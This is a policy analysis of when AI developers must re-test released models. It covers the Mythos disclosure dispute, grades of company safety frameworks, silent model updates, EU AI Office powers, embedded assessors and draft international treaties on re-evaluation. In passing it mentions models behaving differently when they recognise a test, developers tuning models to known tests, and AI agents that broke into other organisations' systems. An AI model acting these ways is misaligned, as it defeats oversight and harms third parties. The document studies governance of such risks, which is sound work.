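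Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February. On 7 April the company announced the model, gave access to selected organisations that build or maintain critical software, and published its analysis of the risks. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the analysis probably came too late under the first rule. Some of Anthropic's launch partners, who included Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already used the model for several weeks. The policy did not define public deployment, and the post's author saw no principled reason to count the release to 40 more organisations but not the earlier release to partners. Anthropic's system card had cited the first rule as the reason for publishing the analysis, which suggests that the company regarded the April release as a public deployment.

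One commenter disagreed, saying that a public deployment is one the general public can use, and the public could not use Mythos. He thought the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier document or plan. Another commenter replied that Anthropic should not be able to imply a commitment and then hold itself only to the literal wording. The discussion includes no reply from Anthropic.

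The author considered the 30-day rule harder to apply. If Anthropic had determined on 24 February that Mythos posed significant additional risks, its deadline would have been 25 March. But the policy set no date for making that determination, so the 30 days might have started later or not at all. Anthropic described the risk of harmful actions by a misaligned model as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers can reasonably disagree about whether that increase is significant.

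The first accusation is more persuasive, mainly because of the system card, but Anthropic can point to the missing definition in its defence. In practice, a delay of a few weeks was at stake. Still, these readers could not agree on whether Anthropic had broken its rule, even with the full policy, the date of first use and a long public analysis. They would have had much less information for judging whether a new scaffold made an eight-month-old model significantly more dangerous.

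Anthropic strengthened some of its internal checks around the same time. In March, before it announced Mythos, it published a policy that gives staff a way to ask informally about possible violations. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report.

### How specific the commitments are

Vague triggers are common in the industry. Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher assessed each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

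The median company scored 18% overall. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%. Two criteria bear directly on re-evaluation. They cover how often a company repeats its tests and how it allows for post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds, when it assesses a model. For full marks on the second, a company must document its method or state the size of its safety margin, and justify the margin with forecasts based on past progress.

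| Company | Overall | How often it tests | Post-training enhancements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 100% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 90% | 0% |
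| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The overall scores are a poor guide to re-evaluation, since these two criteria together make up only 2% of the total. Microsoft, in the middle of the table, makes one of the clearest promises. It commits to re-evaluating models at least every six months to assess progress in enhancements, "including fine-tuning and tooling". Naver, a South Korean company, scores 10% overall but promises tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. OpenAI receives the highest mark, 90%, for matching the elicitation efforts of realistic attackers, but zero for how often it tests.

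Anthropic earned its perfect mark for frequency with a policy it has since replaced, and the current version would presumably score much lower. The grades also measure documents rather than behaviour, so a company with good internal practices but a short framework scores badly. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Even so, the low marks for enhancements matter to outsiders, who can't show that a company broke a commitment unless it made one.

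### Which model did the company test?

A precise promise is also hard to check if outsiders can't tell which version of a model the company tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines this problem at nine developers that sell access to their models and seven companies that host models for others. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves, without public disclosure linking it to a named version and date. A new filter or a different rule for choosing which model answers a request can count, even if the models' parameters stay the same.

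Two researchers assessed the developers on 29 questions, including ones about version names, records of changes and the link between published tests and the model on sale. One scored the developers using public documents and ordinary customer access, and saved more than 270 pieces of evidence. The other checked whether the evidence justified the scores. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

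Most of the nine developers published a good deal about safety. Seven gave numerical test results, and eight kept a public record of changes, but these records covered launches and prices better than changes in behaviour. Only three or four developers (the paper gives both figures) documented behaviour changes for each version, and two flagged changes relevant to safety.

None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can select a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the report does not state which version produced the results. DeepSeek used one name, "deepseek-chat", for a succession of different models over nineteen months.

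Anthropic came closest to linking its test results to the released model. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran the evaluations on the final released version, which has a fixed name. However, some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but outsiders cannot reproduce those scores with the public model.

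A model's behavior can also depend on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Hosts may also store a model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change its answers. Only one of the seven disclosed the precision it used for each model.

Abraham and Bucknall show that outsiders could not tell if a company sold a different model from the one it had tested. They did not catch any company doing this, and they did not measure how often companies make silent updates. The obstacle is not mainly technical. Replicate, one of the hosts, gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version has not changed at all.

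### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has stronger powers than any other outside body. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

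The Office can re-test a model itself. Under Article 92, *Power to conduct evaluations*, it may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has requested from the company is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. A regulation in force since 10 August covers the technical means by which companies must give access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If Heron 2's developer refused to repeat its January puzzles with longer runs, the Office could do so itself.

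It is less clear that the Office could order the developer to do so. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the duty to evaluate systemic-risk models is in Article 55. The Commission can also request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised serious concern, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Relying on the gap would still be unwise, since the Commission can fine the developer for breaking the Act.

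The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked how much access developers give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. A company could answer all three questions without saying when it last tested each model it sells.

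In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. This is encouraging for enforcement, since the Office did not just accept what it received. But the requests concerned break-ins, which attract a regulator's attention in a way that a missed test does not.

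For missed tests, the Office will probably depend on people who know about them. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and firms that build on a model can complain if they think its provider has breached Articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission explains in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Office has few people to follow up such tips. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

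### Assessors inside the companies

Assessors embedded in an AI company may see a problem sooner. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. This goes further than the frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded, none of which promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

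The announced rights allow METR to observe and publish, but not to order a test. If METR noticed that Anthropic's case for an old model relied on results from before a major advance in scaffolds, it could report this publicly, but Anthropic would presumably still decide whether to test again. By contrast, a bank examiner is backed by a regulator that can compel the bank to act.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope, so it may be able to examine an older model only if its agreement includes one. As with METR at Anthropic, their announced role is to assess and publish, and a critical report would not by itself oblige OpenAI to run a new test.

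The AI Office has organised a workshop on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models. Combining these evaluations with oversight by the Office would make sense, because the assessors can see what happens inside a company and the Office can act on what they find.

### Why a missed test is hard to detect

An ordinary customer who suspects that a test is out of date can try to repeat it. Suppose Heron's published score in January was 30%, and a researcher gets 50% in November. Unless the researcher knows that the January version is still running, the higher score could come from an undisclosed update or from better testing. The company should have tested an update before releasing it, whereas better testing would mean that the original assessment was too low. The company's duty may differ, so the researcher cannot tell from the score alone which rule the company broke.

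Outside researchers also have trouble interpreting their results when a company keeps its elicitation methods private. If a researcher finds a new capability using longer runs and a better scaffold, the company may have already used both without saying so, or it may have tested the model badly. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so even a careful repetition may not reveal what it would do in ordinary use.

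Some researchers may not be free to re-test models themselves. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they examined restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either directly or through broad bans on competitive use that could cover it. They propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith and explain their methods.

### Records that would show a test was due

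Abraham and Bucknall would replace the vague "material change" with three more specific triggers. A large enough change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller measurable shift in behaviour would require updated documentation. If a company changed a component such as a filter, a tool or the inference budget, it would have to record the change in a log and disclose that log within a fixed time. They give no final thresholds and warn that companies might tune their models to the rule's tests. Changing the tests regularly, or keeping some secret, would reduce that problem.

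Their triggers mostly concern changes by whoever runs the model. To check the other reasons for re-testing as well, an outsider would need somewhat different records:

| Reason a test is due | Record needed |
|---|---|
| A fixed date | The date of the last test of every model still on offer, and the exact version the company used |
| A change by the developer | A dated log of changes to parameters, tools, filters and inference budgets, with version names |
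| An outside enhancement | A list of the scaffolds and fine-tuned versions the company learned of, when it learned of them, and what it decided |
| Better measurement | The original scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts and any fine-tuning |
| The company's own judgement | A dated decision with reasons, including any decision that no test was necessary |

The last record would have made much of the Mythos dispute easier to settle. If Anthropic had been required to record on 24 February whether the model posed significant additional risks, critics could have argued about its reasons without guessing when the 30 days began. Likewise, if an engineer at Heron 2's developer saw the intrusion scaffold on 18 May, a dated entry would stop the company from claiming in July that it had only just heard of it.

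Much of this information could be public. Publishing a test's date and token budget would reveal little to an attacker and would let anyone see when a result had become old. A detailed account of how testers got a model to break into a network is more dangerous, so the company could show it only to the AI Office or an embedded assessor. The assessor could also confirm that the version on sale has the same identifier as the one in the safety report, which customers cannot do when the model runs on the company's own servers.

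A log can be incomplete because someone leaves out an inconvenient scaffold or because nobody looks for new ones. Assessors with enough access could check the log against engineers' messages and what outsiders have published, and a whistleblower could point them to an omission.

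## How an international agreement could make coverage follow capability

The AI Office can demand records from a company that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU. It has no comparable power over a foreign government, which may learn that a model has become dangerous and not disclose it. An agreement between states could create a duty to re-test models and share the results. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention covers AI systems in general and has no rules tied to the capabilities of general-purpose models.

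Any stronger agreement would need the United States and China. After their presidents met in September 2026, analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI as a risk the two countries share, but saw competition ahead. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A dangerous result in a re-test would be an obvious warning sign to include.

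### What the published drafts cover

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body that tracks AI chips and monitors training. Training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model using more than 10^23 operations.

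The limit on further training is mainly meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using those models, but think governments can stop large modifications to them.

If the agreement had taken effect just after Heron's release, the model would have remained legal, but nobody could have repeated its training run of 8 × 10^24 operations. The March update, at 8 × 10^22 operations, would have needed approval. The technical body could then have tested the updated model, since Article XIII lets it evaluate models "created via declared training or post-training". An update a tenth as large would have needed no report. Neither the July scaffold nor the November result involved any training.

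An old model that nobody trains further therefore falls outside the wording of Article XIII. The commentary is broader and mentions that new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better on some critical measure. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which keeps the same thresholds, describes the article as a power to test new models. Under either reading, the tests are for updating the treaty's thresholds and research restrictions, and no provision specifically requires a state to restrict a model that does badly on them. Article I bans deploying superintelligence, but the draft defines this as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which would exclude a model that could only shut down a power grid.

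Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability, but point out that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training it. This is a good reason to limit new training by compute, but it does not apply to a released model, because testers can run it and measure what it can do. Their other reason for limiting training is that checking how people use a finished model is harder and more invasive than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought this difficulty mattered less, because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that monitoring would become harder the longer an agreement took, and models have improved a great deal since.

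Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* builds on "if-then commitments", an idea that could suit released models better. These commitments take effect when someone finds a red-line capability in an advanced model, which could in principle happen at any time in the model's life.

The detailed recommendations in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) include tests during development but none after release. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. Models above the threshold would undergo evaluations at intervals. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused, but the pause would not take a product off the market. A later gain in capability could bring a model under the treaty only if the institutes chose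 to count it, for example by adding a capability measure to the threshold.

Earlier proposals also start from training. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scholefield and colleagues report that the draft set a threshold of 10^21 operations, which states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review. The campaign group PauseAI would add expected capabilities to a threshold of 10^25 operations, but concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce.

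### A covered model and a first screen

A duty attached only to a training run stops applying when the run ends, so an agreement on re-evaluation should cover the model itself, including all its versions and known enhancements. The EU Code already has usable wording for versions with different tools. An international text would also need to include copies fine-tuned by other people, or open-weight models would largely escape coverage. A smaller model trained on Heron's outputs is harder to classify because it contains none of Heron's parameters. It would be simpler to treat it as a new model.

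"Known" should mean public, or reported to the treaty's secretariat. Otherwise a government could break the agreement by failing to test a scaffold that only a rival's intelligence service had seen. This definition leaves out most gains from secret government data, which Goemans and colleagues count among asset gains. No other state could test for them, and few governments would report them. An agreement on military AI would have to cover them separately.

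A training-compute threshold is still the best first screen, even though it misses later gains in capability. One government can estimate another's computing power without seeing its models. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. Governments would also have less to argue about with a number than with a phrase such as "highly capable". Scher and colleagues compare a compute threshold with the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

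The screen also saves testers from examining every model on the internet. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10^25 operations by 2025. If the number grew to 100 and each yearly assessment took six people a month, the work would occupy 50 full-time testers. A group of governments could afford that many, but the EU's whole evaluation unit has only 36 people. A lower threshold would multiply the work and mostly add harmless models.

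The agreement needs another way to cover models below the compute threshold. It could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but this would bring in many old models that had not improved and could still miss a small one that a scaffold had made much more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 after a year and would then cover Heron, even though better training algorithms do not improve a model whose training is over.

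A relative standard would follow capability more closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general tests. Heron with the July scaffold might qualify as a system even if Heron alone did not. But this definition has the same weakness as the EU's "most advanced" standard, since a dangerous model would no longer be covered once its competitors had improved enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* also acknowledges that some systems may be dangerous in one field despite scoring poorly on general tests.

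A fixed capability level for each type of risk would avoid both problems. In hacking, for example, the agreement might cover a model once any known version completed a specified practice intrusion. The model would then stay covered until the parties agreed to remove it, regardless of what other models could do.

Developers could object that they wouldn't know in January whether the agreement would cover their model by July. The compute threshold covers the largest models regardless, but developers of models just below the capability level would face uncertainty. Governments could reduce it by applying the duties only from the date they notify the developer, and by first requiring a test instead of imposing a penalty. A company also shouldn't be in breach for having sold the model before anyone knew what it could do.

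### Changing the level without renegotiating the treaty

Any level governments choose will go out of date. Ratifying an ordinary treaty amendment can take years, but two older agreements have quicker procedures for technical changes.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years under Article 6, and governments can then adjust the limits on any chemical the protocol already controls under Article 2(9). The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If governments can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes most of both the developing and the developed countries that vote. The change normally binds every party six months after it is officially circulated, without ratification. Governments used this procedure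 in 1990 and 1992 to turn a planned halving of the main CFCs into a complete phase-out, by 1996 in developed countries.

An AI agreement could adjust its compute threshold and capability levels in the same way, and no country could keep the old, weaker limit by declining to ratify the new one. However, the procedure works only for subjects already on the list. Governments had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment of 2016 to restrict HFCs, which had replaced many of the older chemicals, and that amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agreement that listed only hacking and biological weapons would need a similar amendment to cover another type of risk.

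The comparison also fails on measurement, because a model's score depends on the tester's scaffold and budget, while the damage done by a tonne of a given CFC doesn't depend on who measures it. An adjustment also takes at least a year from proposal to effect, by which time a public scaffold will have spread widely. Scher and colleagues' proposal handles emergencies better. The head of its technical body could change a compute threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need approval from the Executive Council, the governing body whose first members would be the United States and China. A re-testing agreement could include the same power for capability levels.

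The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for keeping its technical lists up to date. Its Annex on Chemicals sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules, which determine much of what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. Under Article XV, the Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposed change, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council favours the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change passes. It normally takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General announces it. If any state objects, the full conference of states decides.

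The full procedure can therefore take about 14 months, or longer if there is an objection. In October 2018, seven months after the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding chemicals of that type to the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020. AI testers could not wait that long, because models became far better at the UK institute's simulated attack on a company over a similar period.

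An AI agreement could still use this procedure for an annex on test methods, covering matters such as token budgets, types of scaffold and fine-tuning. The annex should specify only the methods and leave the actual tasks to the treaty's technical staff, who can keep them private and replace them. This secrecy is unnecessary for a list of chemical weapons, because a nerve agent is just as toxic after it is listed, but developers can tune a model to a test they have seen.

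The convention's ban on chemical weapons does not depend on its schedules, and this feature is even more useful for AI. Article II covers any toxic chemical unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has only types and quantities that suit that purpose, so a newly invented nerve agent is illegal as a weapon before anyone lists it. An AI agreement could likewise base the duty to act on what a model can do, and use its annex only to decide which tests states must run routinely.

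### Dates, events and the problem of knowing

A fixed date is the easiest trigger for other governments to check, because they can see whether a report has arrived. An international agreement should therefore require yearly tests, without the EU Code's exception for unchanged models. A year is a long gap between tests, but the date is only a backstop for the triggers that depend on events.

A change by the developer is fairly easy to observe because product launches are public, and the developer's government can require a test before launch. Discoveries by outsiders, such as a new scaffold, are harder to observe. If the deadline for re-evaluation runs from when a government learns of a scaffold, a government that wants to protect its industry has a reason not to look. The secretariat could prevent this by circulating any credible report to all parties, so that none could claim not to have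 known.

After an incident, the evidence may be in a different country from the model's developer, as when a hospital holds the records of an attack carried out with a foreign model. The agreement should require the hospital's government to send the relevant facts to the developer's government, which would otherwise have to rely on news reports when testing for the capability.

Improvements in testing need a different approach because a single one can cast doubt on the earlier assessments of many models at once. If 100 models needed new assessments within two months, and each assessment took six people one month, the parties would need 300 testers. They would have to start with a quick screening test, then fully assess the models whose scores had risen most.

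### Which government must act

Annex 8 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation offers a way to divide the work. The state of design is the country with authority over the organisation responsible for an aircraft's design, and the state of registry is the country where the aircraft is registered. When a country first registers a type of aircraft designed elsewhere, it must tell the state of design. The state of design must then send it any information needed to keep the aircraft safe, and the state of registry must either adopt that information or assess it and take appropriate action.

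For larger aircraft, the state of registry must also have a system for reporting faults to the organisation responsible for the design. If a modification is involved, the report goes to whoever designed it. The state of registry must also require inspections at suitable intervals, or an equivalent system. An aircraft that is no longer airworthy must not fly until someone has restored it.

For Heron, the developer's government would act as the state of design and arrange the re-test. Governments of countries where companies host the model would report problems and act on warnings. If they thought the developer's government was too slow, they could act without waiting for it. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second fatal crash and two days before the United States, which had certified the aircraft.

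This arrangement works for products that cross borders and change after approval. It works less well for open-weight models because downloaded copies, unlike airliners, aren't listed on any national register. Airlines also have a strong interest in reporting faults that could kill their passengers, whereas a criminal who discovers that a model is good at hacking will keep quiet. Finally, AI testers have to look for abilities that nobody may have thought of, while aircraft inspectors mostly look for known kinds of wear and damage.

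The developer's government should report each result to a secretariat, which would send every party a summary. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would receive everything the technical body collects, while other countries could receive less. This reflects where most advanced models come from, but smaller countries might not want to submit their own models on those terms. If a model's developer had shut down or was unknown, the secretariat would have to arrange the test itself.

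### When another government asks for a re-test

Other governments need a way to challenge a country's results, because it could otherwise report reassuring scores every year without testing thoroughly. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the government that raised the concern can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must allow access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

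The weak point is that the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside its scope. That rule is better for re-tests because a government with something to hide could not block one alone.

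A government might also demand re-tests for strategic reasons, such as to delay a foreign competitor's product, occupy its best testers or learn how they work. An agreement could require evidence with each request, limit the number per year and charge the requesting government for baseless ones. It should also let the developer keep selling the model during the test, unless early results are alarming, so that a rival would gain little from a baseless request. Reluctance to make requests may be the bigger problem, since no state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in its first 25 years. This is another reason to have a yearly test that nobody needs to request.

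Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would run its tests in its own or other monitored facilities and could give governments a summary. No country would gain access to another's model without the owner's permission. Scholefield and colleagues expect that a safety institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so institutes would have to accept one another's results. The British and American institutes have jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but American and Chinese officials would need much stronger protections to do the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a subject for research, so governments can't yet rely on a finished solution.

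The government asking for a re-test may also have secrets to protect. If its intelligence service has found a scaffold that makes Heron dangerous, presenting the evidence could reveal the scaffold. The government may prefer to keep the scaffold secret for its own advantage, and no treaty procedure is likely to change that.

### Verifying tests that leave no large training run

The limits in MIRI's draft rely on physical traces. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could allow a data centre to run existing models but fit it with cables too slow for training. A scaffold leaves no such trace. A modest fine-tune doesn't either, because the draft doesn't monitor clusters of up to 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. At that rate it would reach 10^23, the limit for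 further training, in about 73 days.

An agreement that depended on detecting every enhancement would therefore fail. Verifying the re-tests is more realistic, because governments organise them and can repeat them. An inspector would check the model's identifier and the record of the test set-up, then re-run a random sample of the tasks. Scher and colleagues already suggest re-running a data centre's declared work to check that its operator described it truthfully.

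Two runs of the same test will rarely give exactly the same score, even if both are done honestly. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two runs could easily differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 tasks, the difference would usually be less than about 4 points. The parties would need to agree in advance on the number of attempts and the acceptable difference, or a random fluctuation could look like cheating.

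Open-weight models are the easiest to check, because any government can download them and repeat the test itself. For a hosted model, foreign testers would need a visit or special access. Military models may be impossible to check either way. Wagman argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident the other is also constrained, which is especially relevant to military models.

Proving that a model can do something is also much easier than proving that it cannot. One successful intrusion that inspectors can watch and repeat is proof of the capability, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers lacked skill or effort. The agreement should therefore let inspectors bring their own scaffold and spend a fixed budget trying to beat the reported score. If they failed, the other parties could have some confidence, though not certainty, that the model can't do better.

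### What must follow a bad result

MIRI's draft lists many possible responses to violations, from extra monitoring to sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities. A government that re-tests a model and honestly reports a dangerous ability has kept the rules, and the agreement shouldn't punish it, because that would give it a good reason to test badly. Penalties should be for failing to test, hiding a result or doing nothing about it.

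The required action should depend on who controls the model. A developer that hosts its own model can restrict or withdraw it. For an open-weight model, governments can only put requirements on commercial hosts and warn defenders. Defenders should receive the technical details before the secretariat publishes a summary. The restrictions should end when a new test shows that the safeguards work.

### An illustrative clause

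The following clause is an illustration of these choices and does not come from any published draft:

1. This Article covers every version of a model whose training used more than 10^25 operations or which, with any known enhancement, reaches the screening level in Annex A.
2. The developer's State shall ensure a re-test under Annex B every year, before any material change by the developer, and within 60 days of notice of an enhancement, incident or better test that casts doubt on the last result.
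3. It shall report each result to the Secretariat within ten days. Any Party may request a test by submitting evidence of coverage or of such doubt.
4. If a result exceeds the danger level in Annex A, the Secretariat shall warn all Parties, and each Party shall ensure that developers and hosts within its jurisdiction add safeguards or restrict access.

Annex A would contain the capability levels, with adjustments as under the Montreal Protocol and a 30-day emergency power. Annex B would contain the test methods. Notice would begin when a government learned of the problem or when the secretariat circulated a report, whichever came first. A request with adequate evidence would also count as notice.

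**A new scaffold for a hosted model.** A firm outside the developer's country publishes the July scaffold for Heron on 1 July. Heron was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so the agreement doesn't yet cover it. The firm's government finds that Heron can now complete the practice intrusion in Annex A, and the secretariat circulates the evidence on 10 July. The developer's government must finish a test by 8 September and report it by 18 September. If Heron has reached only the screening level, it joins the yearly programme. If it exceeds the danger level, its developer must add safeguards or restrict access, for example by blocking accounts that run the scaffold.

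The clause works here, but slowly. Attackers could use the scaffold for eleven weeks before the report was due. Governments would need powers under their own laws to order temporary restrictions as soon as the evidence looked strong. A better version of the clause might also require a preliminary judgement within a week.

Suppose the developer has published the weights of Heron 3, which was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Someone abroad fine-tunes it on hacking data with 3 × 10^22 operations, 0.1% of what the original training used. This costs roughly $21,000 at 2024 prices. The fine-tune would need approval under MIRI's draft, but they could do it in 22 days on 16 H100s, a cluster too small to be monitored under the draft.

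The illustrative clause covers the modified copy as a version of Heron 3. If the modifier publishes it, any government can test it and submit the evidence. The original developer's government must then arrange a re-test. This may seem unfair when the modifier lives in another country, so the parties might share the cost. A bad result would lead to warnings and removal from commercial hosts, but people who had already downloaded the copy could keep using it.

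If the modifier keeps the copy private, nobody gives notice, and the yearly test is the only protection. That test helps only if Annex B requires testers to try this kind of fine-tuning themselves. They might then find the ability before an attacker does, or at least in time to warn power companies and software makers.

**A better test reveals an old ability.** A public institute finds that Heron 2, unchanged, solves many more of its original hacking puzzles in longer runs. The agreement already covers Heron 2 because it is above 10^25 operations, and the institute's report starts the 60 days. The yearly test would have been due even without the institute's experiment.

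But the clause requires a re-test "under Annex B". If Annex B still prescribes the old token budget, the developer's government could repeat the short test, get the old score and report that nothing is wrong. Changing the annex could take 14 months, so the annex should set only a minimum and require every re-test to include the method that raised the doubt.
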